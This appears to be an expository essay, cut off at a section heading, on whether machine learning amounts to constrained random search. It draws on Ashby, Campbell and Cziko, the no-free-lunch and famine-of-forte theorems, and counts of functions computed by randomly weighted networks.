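# Can machine learning be understood as constrained random search?

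## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A program that sorts photographs or translates French starts as a large adjustable system with arbitrary settings, and a training procedure changes the settings until the system does well on the examples. Some scientists and philosophers think that this procedure, however sophisticated its mathematics, is at bottom a simple process in which candidate systems are generated at random and those that fit past data are kept. On this view, the impressive results come from the constraints that the system's design places on which candidates can be generated and that the data place on which can be kept.

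The physicist Stephen Wolfram states this view in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), where he writes that machine learning is "basically just sampling from the typical complexity one sees in the computational universe". The computational universe is his name for all possible programs, and even very short ones often behave in complicated ways. He argues that training picks out a program whose existing behaviour happens to overlap with the task, rather than building the required behaviour piece by piece. This can succeed because, for many tasks, a great many programs do roughly the right thing. He bases the argument on small systems that he trained with random changes alone, and he infers from them that trained systems mostly have no mechanism a person could explain.

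"Sampling" here could describe the finished systems, the way training arrives at them, or the reason they work on new cases. Evidence for one of these readings is often no evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires a fairly exact idea of what a learning algorithm does and what a random search does.

### Learning and random search

Most current machine learning uses neural networks. A network consists of layers of nodes, which are simple units of calculation. Each node multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights. It adds up the products and a constant of its own (also adjustable, and usually counted among the weights), then applies a fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The network as a whole computes a function from input numbers to an answer, and the weights determine which function. Wolfram's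 opening example has about 100 weights, while a large language model has many billions.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the average squared difference between the network's answers and the correct ones. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The smallest network has one weight *w* and turns an input *x* into *w* × *x*. Suppose *w* is 1 and the only example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The network's answer is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Raising *w* by one tenth of the slope's size, or 1.6, takes it to 2.6. The answer becomes 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64.

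A real network has one such slope for every weight, and the gradient is the full list of them. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus and reuses intermediate results, which avoids testing each weight separately. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version usually used in practice, estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time. The batches and the starting weights are chosen at random, so two runs on the same data generally end with different networks.

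The aim of machine learning is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on cases that were not among the training examples. Low error on the examples is only a means to this aim. A lookup table that stores every example has no error on them but is useless for anything new. Anyone who describes machine learning as a kind of search therefore has to explain why the search should end at a system that generalises rather than at something like a lookup table.

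Random search, in the strict sense, draws candidates from a fixed distribution, tests each one, and keeps the best, or the first that passes. It uses no slopes, and a failed candidate has no influence on the next draw. The distribution is the generator, and the test, usually how well a candidate fits the data, is the selector. For the one-weight network, a random search would draw values of *w* from some range and stop at one close enough to 3.

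### A search small enough to count

With three yes/no inputs, we can write out the whole search. There are eight possible input rows, from 000 to 111, and a function assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Suppose the data label five rows: no for 000, 001 and 010, and yes for 100 and 111. The rows 011, 101 and 110 remain unseen.

Suppose the generator gives each of the 256 functions the same probability, and the selector keeps the first function that agrees with all five labels. The labels fix five answers and leave three open, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions can pass. Each draw passes with probability 8/256, or 1/32, so the search needs 32 draws on average. The search works, and the function it returns makes no errors on its data.

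It predicts unseen rows no better than chance. Of the eight surviving functions, four output yes for the unseen row 101 and four output no, and the split is the same for 011 and 110. A survivor picked at random is therefore right on an unseen row half the time, whatever the correct label is, and a vote among all eight is a tie. More data of the same kind would not help. With seven labelled rows, two functions survive, they give opposite outputs for the last row, and the average search grows to 128 draws.

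So selection by data alone predicts nothing about unseen cases, and a random search can generalise only if its generator favours some functions over others. Suppose the generator first tosses a coin. On heads it picks one of eight very simple functions: always yes, always no, copy one of the three inputs, or reverse one of the three inputs. On tails it picks from all 256 as before. Of the eight simple functions, only "copy the first input" agrees with the five labels. The generator picks it with probability 1/16 + 1/512, or 33/512, and picks each of the other seven functions that fit the labels with probability 1/512. The search now takes 12.8 draws on average instead of 32, and it ends at "copy the first input" 33 times in 40. On any one unseen row, nine searches in ten give the same answer as "copy the first input".

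The selector and the data are the same in both versions, so the whole improvement comes from the generator. But the generator helps only for some true functions. If the true function is the survivor that differs from "copy the first input" on all three unseen rows, the coin-tossing generator is right one time in ten, which is much worse than guessing, and the five labelled rows are the same in either case. A learner's preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. Simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions, is one kind, and whether real networks have it before any training is an empirical question.

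The example also shows how quickly the number of draws grows. Under the uniform generator, every labelled row halves the chance of passing, so *k* labelled rows take 2ᵏ draws on average. Five rows take 32 draws, and a hundred take about 10³⁰, which no computer will ever carry out. For the random-search view to hold at realistic sizes, the search therefore needs either a generator that is vastly more likely than a uniform one to produce functions that fit the data, or a way of building on partial successes.

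### Ashby, Campbell and Cziko

The view is much older than today's neural networks. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, set it out in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that random activity already contains every answer. He coded a short trigonometric equation as 73 binary symbols and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false variants of the equation just as readily. In Ashby's account, a child who doodles equations becomes a mathematician by learning not to write down the wrong ones, and he concluded that a genius deserves admiration for selecting ideas rather than producing them.

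A machine could then couple a random source to a device that selects. One objection is that the designer has to build the selecting device, so the machine can select only what its designer could have selected anyway. Ashby answered that a small selection can set off a much larger one. In his example, he chooses between two plumbers, a selection of one bit, and his secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. He also built a working illustration called the homeostat, a machine of four interacting boxes that kept changing its internal connections until four needles came to rest at their centres. The possible settings, about 300,000 of them, came from a table of random numbers, and nobody had worked out beforehand which ones would work.

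Ashby knew how many trials a random search can need. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the components can be settled one at a time, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which at one per second takes little more than a day. Half of his paper is about ways to reduce the number of trials. Laws and relations among the components shrink the space, knowledge from similar problems rules out whole regions of it, and where the quantity to be improved varies continuously, the searcher can often go to the maximum more or less directly. This last remark comes very close to describing gradient descent, and it raises a difficulty for the idea of *constrained* random search. Ashby counted continuity as another constraint on a search, but one could equally say that a searcher who uses continuity to go straight to the maximum is no longer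 searching at random.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, made the same two-stage idea into a general theory of knowledge. In a 1960 article in *Psychological Review*, he argued that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by blind variation and selective retention. The theory is modelled on natural selection and belongs to the same family as Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. Stein and Lipton (1989), who give a philosophical defence of the theory in *Where Guesses Come From*, explain that biological variation is "blind" in the sense that the likelihood of a mutation is not correlated with the benefit or harm it would bring to the organism.

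A process can be blind even if its variants have causes and some appear a thousand times as often as others, provided that the frequent ones are not frequent because they help. The gradient step in the single-weight network is not blind by this definition. At *w* = 1, a blind change would be as likely to lower the weight as to raise it, but the gradient step raised it because raising it reduced the error.

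Scientists' guesses do not look blind in this sense, which was the standard objection to Campbell from the start. He replied by discussing Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, an early artificial-intelligence program that searched for proofs. One of its rules of thumb was to keep any transformation that made a formula more similar to the desired result. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post about how to read Campbell, quotes his view that such selectivity, where it is apt, "represents already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and so cannot explain an innovative solution. Anything new must come from blind generation within the space that the old wisdom leaves open. Stein and Lipton defend a similar position by analogy with biology. A half-wing may have spread because it helped to trap insects, and only later became the starting point for a wing. In their view,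 the rules that guide a scientist's guesses are mostly leftovers of this kind from earlier, blinder trials.

The coin-tossing generator fits this account well. Someone had built in its preference for "copy the first input" beforehand, without using the five labels. If that was the right function, Campbell would have credited the part of the success due to this preference to earlier knowledge, and only the rest to the search.

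Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows a later paper of Campbell's, holds that every case of non-blindness must be explicable through earlier blind variation and selection, and presents this as a postulate. Campbell's last paper is as broad. According to its editors, Heyes and Frankel (1997), in *Evolution and Cognition*, his "general selection theory" attributes all improvements in fit between systems and their environments to selection. Taken that broadly, the theory is hard to test on any particular learner, because any guidance found in the learner counts as the result of earlier selection. The 2020 post rejects an even looser reading, on which a rule of thumb is "blind" so long as it might fail. Gradient descent might fail too, as might any method used on an open problem, so on that reading the word no longer distinguishes one method from another.

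This kind of vagueness has damaged the debate. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) suspected that half a century of argument over Campbell's theory had settled nothing because neither side had properly defined "blindness". He proposed describing each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness. The comparable question for machine learning is what information about the error is used to produce the next candidate, and we can usually answer it by inspecting the algorithm.

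In *Without Miracles* (1995), Gary Cziko argues that selection accounts for the fit between organisms, minds and their surroundings. He describes with approval the programs that Lawrence Fogel and two colleagues evolved in the 1960s through random mutation. He explains that the mutations were blind in that the faults of the current program gave no information about how to change it, as if a cook with no knowledge of food altered a stew recipe at random and kept whichever pot tasted better. By contrast, he writes that training by backpropagation involves no blind variation and selection, because the difference between actual and desired output changes the weights in a deterministic way calculated to reduce the error. He calls this "instructionist" and considers it the first clear example in the book of adaptive change by instruction.

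Cziko did find trial and error in peripheral parts of the process. A designer has to guess how many nodes to use. A network can also get stuck at a poor solution that every small change makes worse, and the designer then starts again from new random weights or adds noise. Cziko's further claim, that instruction only passes on what the instructor already knows and cannot yield new knowledge, is less convincing, since he also reports that such networks may classify patterns they were not trained on. But his main observation, that the weight changes in backpropagation are not an instance of selection, is more credible because he had every reason to find selection there.

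### Three claims

Wolfram could accept Cziko's point about the weight changes and keep most of his view, because much of it concerns where training ends up. The discussion involves three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

The claim about outcomes is that trained networks are distributed roughly like random draws from all networks of the same architecture (the fixed layout of nodes and connections) that fit the data. To test it, one trains many networks from different starting weights, records which function each computes, and compares how often each function appears with how often it appears among randomly drawn networks that fit the same data. If the coin-tossing generator stood in for the architecture, about 33 in 40 training runs should end at "copy the first input". If nearly all of them ended at a function that makes up only 1 in 40 of the random draws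 that fit the data, the claim would be false for that learner, even though every run had fitted the data. Matching accuracy on unseen cases is weaker evidence than matching frequencies, because quite different collections of functions can have the same accuracy.

The claim about the process is that training itself works by blind variation and selection. We can test it by looking at whether changes to the weights go in helpful directions more often than random changes would, how the number of steps grows with the size of the task, and what happens on tasks where the gradient carries almost no information. The randomness in SGD is not enough to establish the claim, because although the batch is chosen at random, each step is still directed at reducing the error on that batch.

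Neither claim implies the other. A method that relies heavily on calculus could still find the functions that fit the data in the same proportions as random draws would. Conversely, a method like Wolfram's, which makes blind mutations and keeps those that do no harm, may favour the solutions that are easiest to reach from its starting point, and these need not be the ones that random draws would mostly produce. Only random search in the strict sense, with a fresh draw each time, satisfies both claims by construction.

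The claim about the source of success is the most philosophical of the three and the closest to Campbell. On this view, whatever a learner achieves beyond blind sampling comes from its constraints and its data, not from any further power of the algorithm. Theorems about search bear on this claim, and so do experiments that replace gradient descent with a cruder method while keeping the architecture, the data and the measure of error fixed. If randomly drawn networks that fit the data predict unseen cases as well as networks trained by gradient descent, then the gradient contributes only speed. If they predict worse, a defender may still answer that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions is one more constraint. Campbell's treatment of the Logic Theorist makes that answer very easy to give, but the answer also makes the claim irrefutable. To keep the claim testable, one has to decide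 before the experiment what counts as a constraint. The natural choice is to include the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the data and the measure of error, and to exclude the rule for changing the weights.

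## What the theorems on search say about learning

Several theorems limit what any search method can achieve. In the search over functions of three yes/no inputs, a generator without preferences predicted unseen rows no better than chance. The theorems extend this result to every learning algorithm, including gradient descent. A defender of the random-search view can therefore argue that, since no method is better than blind sampling in general, a successful learner succeeds because its constraints fit its problem. The strength of this argument depends on how each theorem averages or counts problems.

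### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for search in 1997. It concerns a finite set of points and a function that gives each point one of finitely many scores. A search algorithm evaluates the points one at a time, never repeating one, and may use all the scores so far to choose the next point. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, any two algorithms have the same chance of producing any particular sequence of scores. An algorithm that always moves toward higher scores therefore finds high scores no sooner, on average, than one that moves toward lower scores or one that picks points at random.

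The proof starts from the fact that choosing a function uniformly is the same as rolling a fair die separately for each point to set its score. The earlier scores carry no information about the score at a new point, so every score there is equally likely however the algorithm chose the point. After *m* points, every sequence of *m* scores therefore has the same probability. For example, there are eight functions that assign a score of 0 or 1 to each of three points. An algorithm that looks at two of the points gets each of the four possible score sequences, such as 0 then 0, on exactly two of the functions, however it chooses the second point.

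Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, appeared in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a person who guesses on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one. So, averaged over the eight histories, a rule that predicts the pattern will continue does no better than a rule that predicts it will break.

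In the general theorem, a learner sees some labelled cases and must label the rest yes or no. If we average over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner is wrong on half of the unseen cases, however many examples it has seen. As in the three-input search, this is because the labellings that agree with the examples split evenly on every unseen case. With more than two possible labels, the error is higher. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general formula, by which a learner choosing among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

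The theorem counts only unseen cases because a learner could otherwise raise its score by repeating labels from memory. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares this restriction to the search theorem's ban on revisiting points. Both exclude successes that are usually of no interest.

Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". This average gives every logically possible problem the same weight, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. In the oatmeal example, the rule "always tasty" is perfect on one history and wrong every time on another. The theorems do not imply that all algorithms work like random search, or even that they do equally well on any particular problem.

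### Learning as a search for a target

An algorithm could reach the same average by doing slightly better than chance on most problems and very badly on a few. In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) asked how many problems an algorithm can do very well on. He described search and learning in one framework so that the answer would apply to both.

A search problem in this framework has three parts. The search space, Ω, is a finite set of candidates. The target set, *T*, contains the candidates that count as successes. The information resource, *F*, is a binary string that encodes whatever evidence the searcher can use, such as a training set or a scoring function. The searcher cannot see *T* directly, and the evidence in *F* about *T* may be informative, noisy or misleading.

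The algorithm receives some initial information from *F* and then works in rounds. In each round, it uses its history (the candidates it has tried and what *F* returned for them) to produce a probability distribution over Ω. A deterministic algorithm puts all the probability on one candidate. The algorithm then draws a candidate from the distribution and adds it to the history, along with what *F* returns for it. Montañez measures performance by *q*, the expected probability that a draw hits the target *T*, averaged over the rounds. The baseline is uniform sampling with replacement, which hits the target with probability *p*, the fraction of Ω in *T*.

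To put classification in this form, suppose that 100 held-out cases each need a yes or a no. Ω contains the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and *T* contains those that differ from the truth on at most ten cases. *F* is the set of training examples, which the learner receives in full at the start. *F* can also return any labelling's error on those examples. The learner uses the examples to produce one labelling, which counts as a single draw.

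Described this way, every learner resembles a random search in that it ends by drawing from a distribution. Montañez proves that *q* equals the chance of hitting the target with one draw from a single averaged distribution. Random search in the strict sense uses a distribution fixed beforehand, but the averaged distribution depends on the information resource and on everything the algorithm does with it.

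Two searches with the same *q* can also be very different. An algorithm that always finds the target on its thousandth draw, and never earlier, has a *q* of 1/1000. A blind search with a one-in-a-thousand chance on every draw has the same *q*, but it has a 37% chance of finding nothing in a thousand draws. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorems to other measures, including one that counts only the final draw. By that measure the first algorithm scores 1 and the blind search scores 1/1000.

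### The famine of forte

The famine of forte theorem limits how many problems can suit any one algorithm. It covers every problem that pairs a target set of *k* candidates with an information resource from a given collection of binary strings of limited length. For any one algorithm, the proportion of these problems on which *q* is at least a required value *q*ₘᵢₙ is at most *p*/*q*ₘᵢₙ, where *p* = *k*/|Ω| and |Ω| is the total number of candidates.

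Suppose the target is one candidate in a million and we want each draw to have a 50% chance of success. The proportion of favourable problems is at most 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If we require only a 1% chance, the limit rises to one problem in 10,000. The limit reaches 1, and so excludes no problems, only when the required chance falls to one in a million, which is the success rate of uniform sampling.

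We can prove the example with a million boxes, one of which contains a prize. Whatever evidence the algorithm receives, it has a total probability of 1 to distribute over the boxes, so it can give at most two of them a probability of one half or more. For that evidence, at most two of the million possible locations of the prize are favourable. This is true for every piece of evidence, so at most two in a million of all the problems are favourable. For larger targets, Montañez uses the fact that the probability falling on a target of size *k*, averaged over all such targets, is exactly *p*. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average *p* can reach *q*ₘᵢₙ in at most a proportion *p*/*q*ₘᵢₙ of cases.

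The proof holds however intelligent the algorithm is, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the count pairs every target with every information resource. In most of these problems, the evidence has nothing to do with the target, so intelligence cannot help, just as it cannot help a learner whose training labels are unrelated to the truth.

Montañez treats useful evidence in a separate theorem. Suppose that targets and information resources occur together with some joint probability distribution. The chance that a draw succeeds is then at most

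(*I*(*T*;*F*) + *D* + 1) / *I*_Ω.

Here the mutual information *I*(*T*;*F*) is the number of bits that the evidence carries about the target. *D* measures how far the targets are from being equally likely, and so how predictable they are without evidence. The 1 allows for luck, and *I*_Ω = −log₂ *p* is the difficulty of the search in bits. In the classification example, about 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings are accurate enough, so the difficulty is about 56 bits by direct calculation (the paper gives 59). If all targets are equally likely and the training examples carry 27 bits about the target, the chance of success is at most 28/56, or one half.

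This inequality is the best mathematical support for the claim about the source of success. An algorithm cannot create information about the target, so it can succeed reliably only if the data are informative or its preferences match a predictable pattern in the targets. But the inequality only sets an upper limit, and two algorithms given the same evidence can use very different amounts of it.

### Search without bias

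A related theorem appears to show that a learner must have built-in preferences. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, fix a target *t* and let the information resource vary according to a distribution 𝒟, which could describe the training sets that a learner might receive. They define the bias of the algorithm as its average probability of hitting *t* minus the probability for uniform sampling:

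Bias(𝒟, *t*) = E[*q*(*t*, *F*)] − *p*.

Their theorem states that if Bias(𝒟, *t*) = 0, the probability of hitting the target on a draw, averaged over the information resources, is exactly *p*, the probability of hitting it by chance. The proof takes a few lines, because this averaged probability equals *p* plus the bias by definition. The theorem therefore only restates its assumption that the algorithm does no better than chance on average.

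"Bias" in the sense of Montañez and colleagues also differs from inductive bias, because it combines what the learner assumed with what it learned from the evidence. Suppose that the training set always contains the correct label for every case, and the learner copies the labels. Its bias is then as large as possible, although it needed no preference among hypotheses, since only one labelling fits the data. We therefore cannot use the theorem to work out how much the assumptions and the evidence each contributed.

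A more informative result in the same paper is that any algorithm's biases toward all targets of a given size add up to zero, so an algorithm biased toward some targets must be biased against others. The paper also works out a case with 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, of which 2¹⁰ are good enough. If the algorithm has no bias toward these, the chance that it receives a training set that lets it succeed at least half the time is at most 2⁻⁸⁹.

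### Conservation of information and the argument against evolution

Montañez also expresses an algorithm's advantage over uniform sampling in bits, as log₂(*q*/*p*), a measure called active information that he takes from William Dembski and Robert Marks. Succeeding half the time on a one-in-a-million target is an advantage of about 19 bits. The famine of forte implies that an algorithm has an advantage of *b* bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all problems, so finding such a problem blindly is itself a search with a difficulty of at least *b* bits. Such results are called "conservation of information". Dembski and Marks also apply the idea to choosing a search method, arguing that finding one that beats blind sampling is at least as hard as the original search.

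Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, uses this reasoning against evolutionary theory. He argues that mutation and selection can do better than blind sampling only if the environment already contains suitable information, and that this information ultimately requires an intelligent source.

Critics object to the inference rather than to the mathematics. The theorems give the proportion of favourable problems among all logically possible ones, but nothing suggests that natural environments are a uniform random sample of them. Organisms with slightly different genes usually have similar bodies and similar chances of survival, for ordinary physical and chemical reasons. If the fitness function were drawn uniformly at random, a single mutation would change fitness as completely as replacing the whole genome. Active information is only a comparison with a uniform baseline, and a process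 can depart from that baseline without anyone supplying the difference. Evolution also has no target fixed in advance.

Montañez writes that a close match between an algorithm and a problem needs an explanation. This is reasonable, but design need not explain the match, even when people designed the algorithm. Engineers chose the architectures of neural networks partly because earlier versions had worked on similar data. Their choices could work on new data only because the new data resembled the old, and engineers did not arrange that resemblance.

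### Whether real problems resemble the average

Critics of Wolpert's theorems mainly object to the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that giving equal weight to all labellings amounts to assuming that examples carry no information about unseen cases, an assumption under which no algorithm can learn.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this criticism quantitative in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Regular data have short programs, but almost all possible data do not, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For example, at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no usable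 pattern.

They used this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If a classifier assigns high probability to the correct labels, we can use it to compress them, since a standard code uses few bits for probable labels. The compressed file must also include a description of the classifier. Random labels are almost never compressible, so on a large enough set of them, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples used to train it.

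The same reasoning can be used to test real data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data from many fields and on two standard collections of small photographs, then added up the bits needed for the labels, the network and the decompression program. For the photographs and most of the tables, the total was much smaller than the number of bits in a plain list of the labels, which rules out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence. They also rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the compressed networks were simple enough for a mathematical bound to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases. A preference for simple functions therefore seems useful far beyond the data an architecture was built for.

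This evidence is subject to a selection effect, since people seldom publish data sets in which there is nothing to learn. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that data can be learned from. A good encryption program is short, so its output is compressible in Kolmogorov's sense, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. Still, the experiments show convincingly that the problems people give to learning systems are nothing like a uniform sample.

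Wolpert anticipated the objection and argued that a user who says the world is not uniform has to show that it departs from uniformity in a direction that favours the user's algorithm, since just as many departures would favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified the uniform distribution, or even assigning probabilities to possible worlds. They keep a weaker statement that needs no average. They say that for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This shows that every such learner needs an inductive bias, but gives no reason to think that all biases are equally good.

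Montañez answers the objection differently, arguing that it does not affect his theorems because they count favourable problems instead of averaging over all problems. The count is the same whichever problems arise in practice. But if most of the problems that arise are among the two in a million that suit an algorithm, the algorithm will succeed most of the time. Montañez accepts that an algorithm can do well only if the actual distribution of problems favours it, and the critics' objection requires no more than this.

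### Queries and computation

Wolpert and Macready count the points that an algorithm visits, and Montañez counts draws, but neither counts computation. In the classification example, the learner receives all the training data before its only draw. Before that draw, it might run gradient descent for a week or test random networks until one fits. If the two methods produce the same labellings with the same probabilities, they have the same *q*. The theorems treat the algorithm as a black box, so they cannot distinguish these two processes, as the claim about the process is meant to do.

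This omission also affects the claim about the source of success. Suppose the evidence is the product of two large primes and the target is the smaller one. The evidence determines the target completely, so the information bound allows an algorithm to succeed every time on its first draw. Yet nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Montañez recognises this gap when he writes that enough information ensures success for an algorithm "perfectly mining" it. In practice, extracting the information is often the hard part, and an algorithm that does it in a day instead of a billion years has contributed something that the bound does not measure. Theories that limit the learner to statistical queries (questions about averages over the data) come closer to measuring how much computation gradient training needs.

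### Guarantees that depend on a model

Learning theory also contains positive results, which seem at first to contradict Wolpert. A standard method, empirical risk minimisation, takes a set of possible rules and a set of examples, and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such methods model-dependent, where the model is the set of rules. If the examples and the future cases come independently from the same source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln *N* / (2*n*)), where *N* is the number of rules and *n* the number of examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. A method that instead picks the rule with the most errors on the examples ends up close to the worst rule in the set.

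Wolpert's theorem is consistent with this because, under his uniform average, the best and the worst rule in the set both have an error rate close to one half when the guarantee is tight, so a rule close to the best is little better than guessing. The guarantee is useful only if the set contains a good rule, and the learner's bias enters through the choice of that set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that the choice of model needs its own justification, which eventually leads back to the philosophical problem of induction.

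This guarantee does not depend on how the learner finds the rule with the fewest errors. It applies equally to a learner that draws rules at random until it has tried them all and to one that uses calculus. For small sets of rules, then, the claim about the source of success is well supported, since the choice of rules and the data account for the guaranteed performance, and the search method affects only how much computation the search takes.

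Neural networks fit this picture less easily. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives a limit of about 15 on the excess error, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Many of these settings fit the training data perfectly, and they can differ greatly on new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that SGD tends to reach particular kinds of solution, such as those that are robust to small changes in the weights. They conclude that deep learning has no clean separation between the learning algorithm and the inductive bias.

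A successful network must therefore have a bias that suits its problem. The theorems do not show whether that bias comes mainly from the architecture and starting weights or from the gradient steps, and the claim about the source of success in neural networks depends on which it is.

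## What networks with random weights compute

We can see how much bias comes from the architecture and the starting weights alone by leaving out the training. We draw a network's weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat many times. The frequencies of these functions describe the generator that a random search over weights would use. They also describe where gradient descent starts, since its initial weights are drawn in much the same way.

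### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes the "parameter-function map". Some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others, so the functions may not be equally likely even if all the settings are.

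A single node is enough to show this. Suppose it has one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, a weight *w* and a constant *b*, and it outputs yes when *w* × *x* + *b* is positive. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input, and reverse the input. If we draw *w* and *b* evenly between −1 and 1, "always yes" and "always no" each have probability 3/8, while copying and reversing each have probability 1/8. Copying is less likely because fewer settings have both a negative *b* and a *w* large enough to outweigh it. Many different settings also compute the same function. For example, multiplying *w* and *b* by the same positive number never changes the function.

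### Counting the functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions for a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 nodes, one output and 2,001 weights. The nodes in the two layers replaced negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, which gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

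In samples of ten million to ten billion draws, the same functions came up repeatedly, and their frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the number of draws allowed. A function that appears ten times in ten billion draws has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, which is 3 × 10²⁹ times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. Changing the spread of the weights, or drawing them from a uniform instead of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, made very little difference to the overall curve.

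When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank *r* was close to 1/(88.7 × *r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most frequent function comes up about once in 89 draws and the thousandth most frequent about once in 89,000. They extended the formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions and estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability much below 10⁻¹⁰.

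This unevenness can make a hopeless search feasible, but not when the target function is far down the frequency ranking. Suppose the data label 64 of the 128 rows. With a uniform generator, a search needs 2⁶⁴ draws on average, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. If the true function is the millionth most frequent in the network's distribution, the formula gives an average of at most 89 million draws, because drawing the true function is enough to fit the labels. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that when the target is simple, a random search may need only a few trials to fit the data.

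### Probability and complexity

The ranking shows that the generator is uneven, but testing whether it favours *simple* functions requires a measure of complexity. The natural choice, Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on file compression. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm divides such a string into "words", starting a new one whenever it can no longer copy from what came earlier. They averaged the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied by log₂ 128, which is 7. The function "copy the first input" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, so it has only a few words, while an irregular string has many.

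All the frequent functions had low complexity. The pattern was similar with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or how often its output changes when one input changes. These measures agreed with each other only roughly.

The researchers had expected this pattern because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of drawing the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is its approximate complexity in bits, then

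log₂ *P*(*f*) ≤ −*a* × *K*(*f*) + *b*.

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function. With *a* = 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound depends on the same link between probability and code length that Goldblum and colleagues used to compress labels. A computer given a short description of the network and the distribution of its weights could in principle calculate the probability of every function and assign each one a code, which would be about 10 bits long for a function with probability 1/1024. This code and the computer's input together specify the function, so a function without a short description cannot be frequent.

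The bound has several conditions:

- The map must be simple compared with a typical output.
- There must be many more inputs to the map (here, settings of the weights) than outputs (functions), and a large number of outputs.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- It must not mainly produce outputs that look random but have a short recipe, such as the digits of π, because compression would wrongly rate them as complex.

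The first condition holds for large enough networks, because the description of the recipe "fill in the weights and evaluate every row" grows much more slowly than the list of outputs. But with seven inputs, a typical function takes only 128 bits to write down, and a full description of the recipe is probably at least that long, so the evidence for the bias in this small network comes from the count rather than the theorem.

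The bound also sets only a maximum probability for each function, and it allows some simple functions to be very rare. A generator that gave every function a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ would satisfy it, so the bound does not prove that any map is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge.

### Which parts of the design produce the bias

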